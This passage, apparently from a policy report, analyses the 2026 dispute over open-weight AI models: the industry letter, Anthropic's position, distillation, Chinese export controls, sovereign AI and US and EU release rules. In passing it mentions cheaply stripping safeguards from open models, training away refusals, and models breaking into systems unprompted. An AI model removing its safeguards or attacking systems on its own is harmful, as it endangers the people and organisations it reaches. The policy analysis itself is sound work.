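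By 23 July the argument had turned to how Moonshot built the model. A White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published the open letter that defended open weights as important to American leadership. The first signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first, but did so over the following weekend. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

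Anthropic refused to sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights the same day, one day early.

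The two documents disagree less about a ban than the quarrel made it seem. The comparison below covers the letter's requests and Anthropic's three measures, which concern chips, distillation and testing.

| Issue | The industry letter | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on open weights | Avoid premature restrictions | No ban on open weights as a category |
| Chips and computing | Give start-ups and researchers more access to computing | Sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and stop smuggling |
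| Distillation | Treat it as a normal technique, and use targeted legal and commercial rules against unlawful copying | Crack down on distillation on an industrial scale |
| Safety | Fund shared evaluation tools, and base protections on demonstrated harms | Require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
| Other public support | Invest in shared datasets and training tools | None proposed |

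The letter and Amodei differ most about safety. Under the letter's approach, the government would wait for evidence of harm before adding protections, which avoids burdening harmless models. Amodei wanted tests to find the danger beforehand. He also rejected the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, which requires China's agreement. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, because they would endanger China too.

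The administration did not impose a ban that summer. Sobolik's *America's NIMBY Problem* credits the letter with persuading the administration not to respond to Chinese distillation. The letter probably helped, but the 2025 proposals had failed without one, and the enforcement problem remained. Officials have since discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The plan would cover companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, and DoorDash had signed the letter. Customers and investigators would learn where a model came from, but not whether it was safe.

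An analyst writing for CNAS (2026) in August wanted the government to gather better evidence about the risks of Chinese models and act directly against the companies that develop them, rather than ban the models or be complacent about them.

### What the distillation dispute is about

A laboratory could distil a rival's closed model by sending it a very large number of questions through many accounts, then training its own model on the answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this to Claude in "industrial-scale distillation campaigns", according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

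Amodei worries that distillation partly defeats the controls on chips, because it takes much less computing than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, but cannot make them equal or better. If he is right, distillation helps explain why the gap is short, and stopping it might lengthen the gap, though neither Amodei's statement nor the letter includes an estimate of how much.

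The letter's signatories replied that developers commonly use one model's outputs to improve or evaluate another, and that the government should not confuse this with theft. Willison found this support for distillation the only surprising part of the letter. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* interprets the passage as rejecting the charge that Kimi K3 is based on stolen material. That goes further than the letter, which never mentions Kimi K3 and accepts that unlawful copying from closed models is a legitimate concern.

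Amodei said that Anthropic also wanted targeted rules. The scope of those rules is unresolved. The letter does not define unlawful copying, and Amodei does not say how many questions make an operation industrial. A rule against fake accounts and the evasion of regional blocks would not affect ordinary customers, but a rule against training on any model's answers would also apply to a university that uses a few thousand of them to improve a small model.

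Critics also accuse Anthropic of inconsistency, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect whether distillation weakens chip controls. The public evidence about Kimi K3 is thin, since Nvidia's chief denied the White House official's accusation, and the accusation doesn't show how much distillation contributed. Copying answers alone would probably not have put Kimi K3 ahead of Fable 5 on any ranking, so Moonshot must have done a good deal of its own work.

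A ban on open weights would not stop distillation, because a company could keep the distilled model closed and sell access to it. Chinese officials now worry about distillation too. According to FDD (2026), the Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai and discussed tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models. Such penalties would be hard to enforce for open-weight models, since anyone can run the model on a private machine and collect its answers.

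### What each side stood to gain

Most signatories had a commercial reason to sign. Nvidia sells chips that run open models, whoever develops them, and Amodei's proposed export controls would reduce its sales in China. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave can charge for hosting free models. Uber, Spotify and other businesses that put AI in their products benefit from cheaper models, and so do the start-ups that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in. Security companies such as CrowdStrike can use open models in their own work.

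American companies that develop open models have mixed interests. Meta, Arcee AI and Reflection would have fewer strong competitors if the government banned only Chinese models, but a wider restriction could stop their own releases. The letter was easy for them to sign because its call for freedom covers open models in general and never mentions China. OpenAI and Google earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, but both also publish open ones. They gave up little by signing, and their signatures left Anthropic as the only leading American developer outside the coalition.

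Anthropic's proposals also fit its interests. Chip controls would slow its Chinese rivals, and action against distillation would protect its products. Amodei admitted that a ban on Chinese models would shield American companies from competition, but said that had never been the goal. Anthropic's call for mandatory testing is harder to explain by self-interest, because the testing would cover its own models too.

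### China's support for openness and control

Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that China should encourage open source and openness, and many people abroad took this as a promise to keep publishing weights. Webster notes that Xi then turned to awareness of risk and the need to keep AI secure and controllable, and ended by calling for better protection against loss of control. The phrase about openness also dates from a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed.

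Open weights serve Chinese security in ways that a closed model wouldn't. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run a model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. Cheung and Wang add that publishing the weights compensates for a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as America.

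A Z.ai engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because few people have the hardware to run them at a threatening scale and the United States already has stronger ones. This is not very reassuring, because anyone can rent Kimi K3 by the token, and AISI's tests showed that attacks with its successor are cheap.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end open releases, since the Chinese government already monitors the platforms dissidents would have to use to organise. A major cyberattack or a demonstration of AI-assisted biological weapons seems more likely to end them. Officials may also feel they have time, because they expect American companies, which are about six months ahead, to run into new dangers first. That would give them warning about a capability, but not about every accident or altered copy, and the warning would come too late for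 weights that Chinese companies had already published.

Chinese scholars have proposed a tiered system. Under the version Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May, developers would register basic open technology with the government. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would generally not publish technology central to national security.

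On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls that cover 23 AI technologies and resemble parts of this idea. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists a ban on exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters could face restrictions, according to China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters.

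China's draft AI export rules would exempt technology already published as open source and simplify licences for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), so they would not ban open weights. The draft had not stopped even very large releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, before the consultation closed on 15 November.

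But the draft also exempts access through APIs, websites and apps. If officials applied the licences strictly, Chinese companies could still sell foreigners access to their models, but would need permission to give them a new model to run themselves. Foreign customers might then be able to use new models only through services that the supplier can cut off.

### Why other countries want downloadable models

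The US order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 took both models offline for nearly three weeks and showed foreign customers that they could lose access to a closed model they relied on. Lawfare describes the order as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of chips. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, and a day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Lawfare calls all three announcements responses to the American order. The publicity may have been a response, but Z.ai must have started training GLM-5.2 before the order.

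A government that already has a model's weights is safe from such orders. Saif Khan said at the CNAS event that much of the world would probably come to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, at least to some extent.

So far, governments have depended more on American open models than the download figures suggest. CNAS keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, which one of the index's co-authors analyses in consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Of the 50 language model projects in the index in January 2026, at least 23 built on an existing open model, and some used several. Llama accounted for 14 of the 36 uses, Mistral's models for seven, Google's Gemma for six and Qwen for five. Four of the five Qwen projects began in 2025, in Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Uganda. The index shows that Chinese influence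 is small but growing, although it doesn't cover the companies and individuals who make up most of Qwen's users.

These projects assume that someone will keep publishing good models. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), Vivek Chilukuri saw the Chinese draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights, which could affect countries that want control over their own AI. American companies are no safer as suppliers, since many national models were based on Llama when Meta stopped publishing its best models. Chilukuri's concern is well founded even if China never adopts a strict rule, because Alibaba and Moonshot could withhold the weights of their next models for commercial reasons.

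If new releases stopped, a country would keep the models it had downloaded, but they would fall further behind the best closed models. In Mozilla's trend, the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. As a rough estimate from that trend, a year without open releases would increase the lag from 4.4 months to 16.4, and the best closed models could handle tasks about 7.9 times as long as the best open ones could (2^(16.4/5.5)). This might not matter to a ministry that uses a model to translate letters, but a national cybersecurity agency would be defending networks with a far weaker model than its attackers might have.

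A country can keep training a downloaded model, which would slow the decline, but it would need more chips and skilled staff every year to keep up. It could also use models from several countries, so one government's decision would not affect them all. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns Europeans that adopting Chinese models uncritically would only replace one dependency with another.

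Building a model from scratch offers the most independence, and 21 of the projects in the CNAS index do so at least in part. Apertus shows what this approach can achieve and how far it remains from the frontier. Countries could share the cost by training a model together. They could agree in advance that every member keeps the weights, data and code, so that any member could carry on if the others withdrew, provided it could still get the computing power.

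## Laws and rules on releasing model weights

Laws on publishing weights can apply to the developer that releases them, the host that runs them for paying customers, or the deployer that uses them. The country each is in matters a great deal. For example, a laboratory in China might publish a model with strong hacking skills. An American cloud company could then host it, an American bank could use it to look for flaws in its own software, and a criminal gang could download it.

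In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese open models. They cite an American developer's finding that the newest model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. They add that anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

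### Monitoring without restriction

In July 2024 NTIA recommended that the US government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them yet. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It wanted agencies to collect evidence of risk, compare it with thresholds, and be ready to respond if the risk grew, possibly by limiting access to later models.

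Monitoring puts duties only on the government, so it places almost no burden on open developers. It also does not affect copies that people already have. Officials can get some warning of what open models may soon be able to do by testing closed models, which AISI estimated were 4 to 7 months ahead in hacking. But a warning is of limited use unless somebody has the power to act on it, and NTIA could only advise.

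In the example, the bank would learn from monitoring that attackers were about to get a better tool, but monitoring would not require the laboratory, the host or the bank to do anything.

### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

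| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
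| Test for serious risks, reduce them, report incidents and keep the model secure | No | No | Yes |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. For the larger Olmo 3, that gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.9 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, a ninth of the threshold. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10²⁵, so its developer would lose the exemption.

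The exemption depends on a model's licence as well as its size. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model does not qualify if its licence requires some commercial users to get separate permission. Kimi K3's licence does this, so Moonshot probably could not claim the exemption for that model at any size.

For models below the computing-power threshold, the remaining duties cost little to meet, though a summary of the training data may help copyright holders sue. Developers of models above it must pay for serious testing. Computing power is a rough guide to danger, since a small model trained on a stronger model's answers could be good at hacking and still fall below the threshold. The duty to keep a model secure also achieves little once anyone can download the model.

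The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. Withdrawal would end official downloads but would not remove copies that people already have. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is large. The threshold suggested in the guidelines is a third of the computing used for the original training, and training a model to stop refusing requests falls well below this threshold.

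### The American review before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain AI models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August officials described the details to leading AI companies. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the government asked companies to submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. American open-weight models were exempt. Submission was voluntary, but executives thought refusing would be risky, especially if a safety problem came to light later.

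*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The exemption may not be permanent. An open-weight model could still face review if its abilities jumped, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on American coverage.

The exemption spares American open developers a delay at a time when the US government wants them to compete with Chinese ones. The strongest American models were also closed when officials wrote the framework. But on safety grounds, open-weight models need the delay more than closed ones, because developers can't correct them after release. Exempting weak models would make more sense than exempting open ones.

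The rules were also secret. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish them, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirms that it still had not done so in September. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right asked for publication and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A small laboratory therefore could not tell how much better its models would have to become before the government took an interest.

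Later steps put new duties on some companies that publish weights. On 29 September, several AI companies and the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Meta and Nvidia both publish open-weight models, so an auditor might examine one before release. But auditing a company is different from testing each of its models, and there is no clear public sign that the accord ended the exemption.

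None of this applies to the laboratory in China. The review covers American companies, and the laboratory has not signed the accord.

### Bills pending in December 2026

Congress was considering much stronger rules. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, members of the House proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

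*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier models that existed by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who tests the model | What happens before release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators placed inside companies | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
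| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The developer needs a licence for each advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |

For open weights, the power to block a release matters far more than the power to halt a model later, because a halting order can't stop copies that people have already downloaded. The SAFE AI Act would introduce emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Eighteen months is more than twice the longest lag between closed and open models in AISI's July estimate, so models as good at hacking as today's closed ones could be free to download long before those measures took effect.

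Testing costs would fall hardest on the most open developers. A $5 million evaluation, for example, would cost Ai2 nearly twice as much as the final training of its larger Olmo 3 reasoning model. A law could avoid this by exempting models that score well below the frontier on cheap initial tests, or by having the government pay for the evaluations.

In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls for mandatory safety testing of every model, Chinese or not. This is fairer than judging a model by its nationality, but a Chinese laboratory could release its weights online without having the model tested. American officials would then have to act against companies that host or use the untested model, and would need the legal power to do so.

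### Where export controls can work

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not cover published weights; American export law generally excludes information that anyone can obtain. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

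In June 2026, the US government required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. According to the R Street Institute, this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everybody. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the controls were difficult to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere.

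A similar order would amount to a ban on publication for an American open developer, because putting weights on a public website exports them to every country. Just Security argues that such controls would be disruptive and easy to get around, and that it would be better to choose how to release each model based on its risks.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. The R Street Institute holds that such controls work only where there is something physical to track. In *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, Schiffer (2026) thinks that controls on chipmaking equipment still have an effect but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

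The best opportunities to intervene with the Chinese laboratory come before it publishes anything. The United States can restrict sales of chips and the machines that make them, and can stop American cloud companies from renting chips to the laboratory. These measures might delay or weaken the model, but they also raise costs for Chinese developers of harmless models, since a chip seller can't know what a buyer will train.

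Laws can do little to control a model after its weights are published. Z.ai is already on the U.S. Entity List, which restricts what Americans may supply to listed companies, but Americans still download its models.

### Bans on use

A government can also tell organisations not to use a model. The US Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the order's date as 24 July, although the public notice did not appear until October. The order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek's technology, but it excludes national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions. Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reports that the department cited data protection and the risk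 of malware.

This order applies because of a model's origin, not a test result. An agency has to remove a copy of DeepSeek even if it runs safely on the agency's own machines, but can keep a model with the same abilities from another Chinese company. A bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would extend the ban to all models from countries the government considers adversaries, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

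The House investigation went further. Its twelve recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees had in mind Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress eventually had to spend $5 billion to replace. They think models will be harder to trace than that equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. So they also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

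Such a list would be useful with or without a ban, because when researchers find a fault in a model, a hospital or bank could check whether any of its software was affected. But the list would create some work for small suppliers, and it depends on every company in the chain knowing and admitting where its model came from.

A ban takes customers away from foreign open developers and may help American developers. Companies that built on the banned model pay to replace it and test everything again. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, which it said lowered costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Another bill relies on persuasion, promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress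 advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

If the bank in the example were barred from using Chinese models, it would have to find another way to check its software, while the gang could keep using its copy. In the autumn, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A rule about what American agencies buy would not have prevented such use.

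### Liability and safe harbours

Liability leaves developers free to release model weights but makes them pay for some of the harm. The SAFE AI Act would hold a developer responsible for unintended actions that its model takes against other people. That description fits a model that breaks into a company unprompted, but it fits less well when a gang orders the break-in, because the model then does what its user intended. Another House draft would make it easier for victims to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

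Unlike a licence, liability can apply to copies that are already public, if the law covers models released before it passed. But a developer that earns nothing from a download and cannot see how the model is used afterwards may be unable to insure against the worst outcomes. A university might stop publishing models, while a large company could accept the risk.

A safe harbour would protect developers from liability if their models had passed agreed tests, perhaps unless the developers had been reckless. This would give a careful university some certainty. Victims would bear more of the loss when a test missed a risk, so the tests would have to cover what the model can do after somebody removes its refusals.

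The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* also proposes a safe harbour, but from antitrust law. American laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, Gupta, Fuller and Speer would have them publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, provided the models first pass independent risk evaluations. They argue that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are one-offs that developers can't plan around.

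This is one of the few proposals that would increase the number of open models, and it would bind only companies that chose to claim the protection. A regular schedule would help businesses that had depended on Meta's open models before it stopped publishing its best ones. It would also put pressure on evaluators to pass models, since failing one would break the schedule. If models kept passing just before their scheduled release, that would be a reason to doubt the tests.

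Neither kind of safe harbour would bind the Chinese laboratory. American victims could sue it, but would struggle to collect damages unless it had assets in the United States. It would be easier to sue the host and the bank, though for their own negligence rather than for publishing the model. Both might switch from the Chinese model to a good American alternative, which would help the bank's independence more than its safety from the gang.

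### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a law that stops someone from publishing weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require permission before publication. A mandatory licence for open weights would be a prior restraint if weights count as speech.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment mostly doesn't protect the distribution of weights. Programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights serve mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a safety law would restrict weights because of what they do, not what they express. Courts have allowed such restrictions even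 on source code, which is much more expressive.

Others see language models as speech in their own right, because developers make them out of human expression. An article in Lawfare calls them "pure speech" that deserves the strongest protection. The government would then have to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. A rule limited to models that had demonstrated dangerous hacking skills might meet that standard, but a ban on all weights above a certain size probably would not.

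The argument from function seems stronger for the weight files themselves, since nobody can read an opinion in 2.8 trillion numbers. But it would not justify every rule about them. If the government refused a licence because a model criticised the president, it would be punishing expression, even though nobody can read the weights.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but would build free speech protections into any licensing scheme anyway. The main protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Under that ruling, the government had to quickly approve a film or go to court, it had to prove its case there, and the court had to rule promptly. A licensing law also needs clear criteria, so that officials can't refuse a model because they dislike the company.

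Approval to release weights could depend on scores on named tests of hacking or biology, with a fixed period for testing and a quick appeal. Unlike a film shown by mistake, released weights can't be withdrawn, so automatic approval after a missed deadline would give the public a permanent copy of a model that nobody had finished testing. The agency would need enough staff and computing power to finish on time, and a quick way to ask a court for an extension. Open developers would still face a delay, but they would know how long it could last.

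The Chinese laboratory has little claim to First Amendment protection, which generally doesn't extend to foreigners abroad. But in 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign publications, so the host or the bank could challenge a ban. In January 2025 the Court upheld a law against TikTok's Chinese owner, largely because of the data the app collected about Americans. That reasoning gives less support to a ban on a model that runs on an American server and sends nothing to China. The DeepSeek order is legally safer because the government has wide freedom to choose its own software.

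### The foreign laboratory under each rule

The comparison assumes that the laboratory has no offices or assets in the United States.

| Rule | Laboratory in China | American host | American bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, as NTIA recommended | No duty | No duty | No duty, but may get a warning |
| EU AI Act | Duties if it offers the model in Europe | None, unless it retrains the model heavily | None as a developer, unless it retrains the model heavily |
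| Current US review | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Mandatory testing in the US | Bound on paper at most | Could have to refuse an untested model | Could have to refuse an untested model |
| Export controls | Fewer chips, but free to publish | May have to refuse to rent chips to the laboratory | Free to use the model |
| Federal ban on use | Loses government customers | Cannot sell the model to the agencies covered | Unaffected, unless it supplies those agencies |
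| Wider ban on sensitive uses | Loses more customers | Loses customers in those sectors | Must stop using the model for the functions covered |
| Liability | Can be sued, but rarely made to pay | Liable for its own negligence | Liable for its own negligence |

Only the Chinese government could reliably stop the laboratory before it published, and Webster considers that government undecided about open releases. The gang is already breaking the law by hacking, so a rule about models gives it no new reason to stop.

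American law has the most power over the company that hosts the model. It could require hosts to check who their customers are and look for signs of an attack, without forbidding anyone to publish weights. This would add to hosts' costs and reduce their customers' privacy. It would not affect a gang that ran the model on its own hardware, and a gang turned away by one host could also try another, perhaps in a country with no such law.
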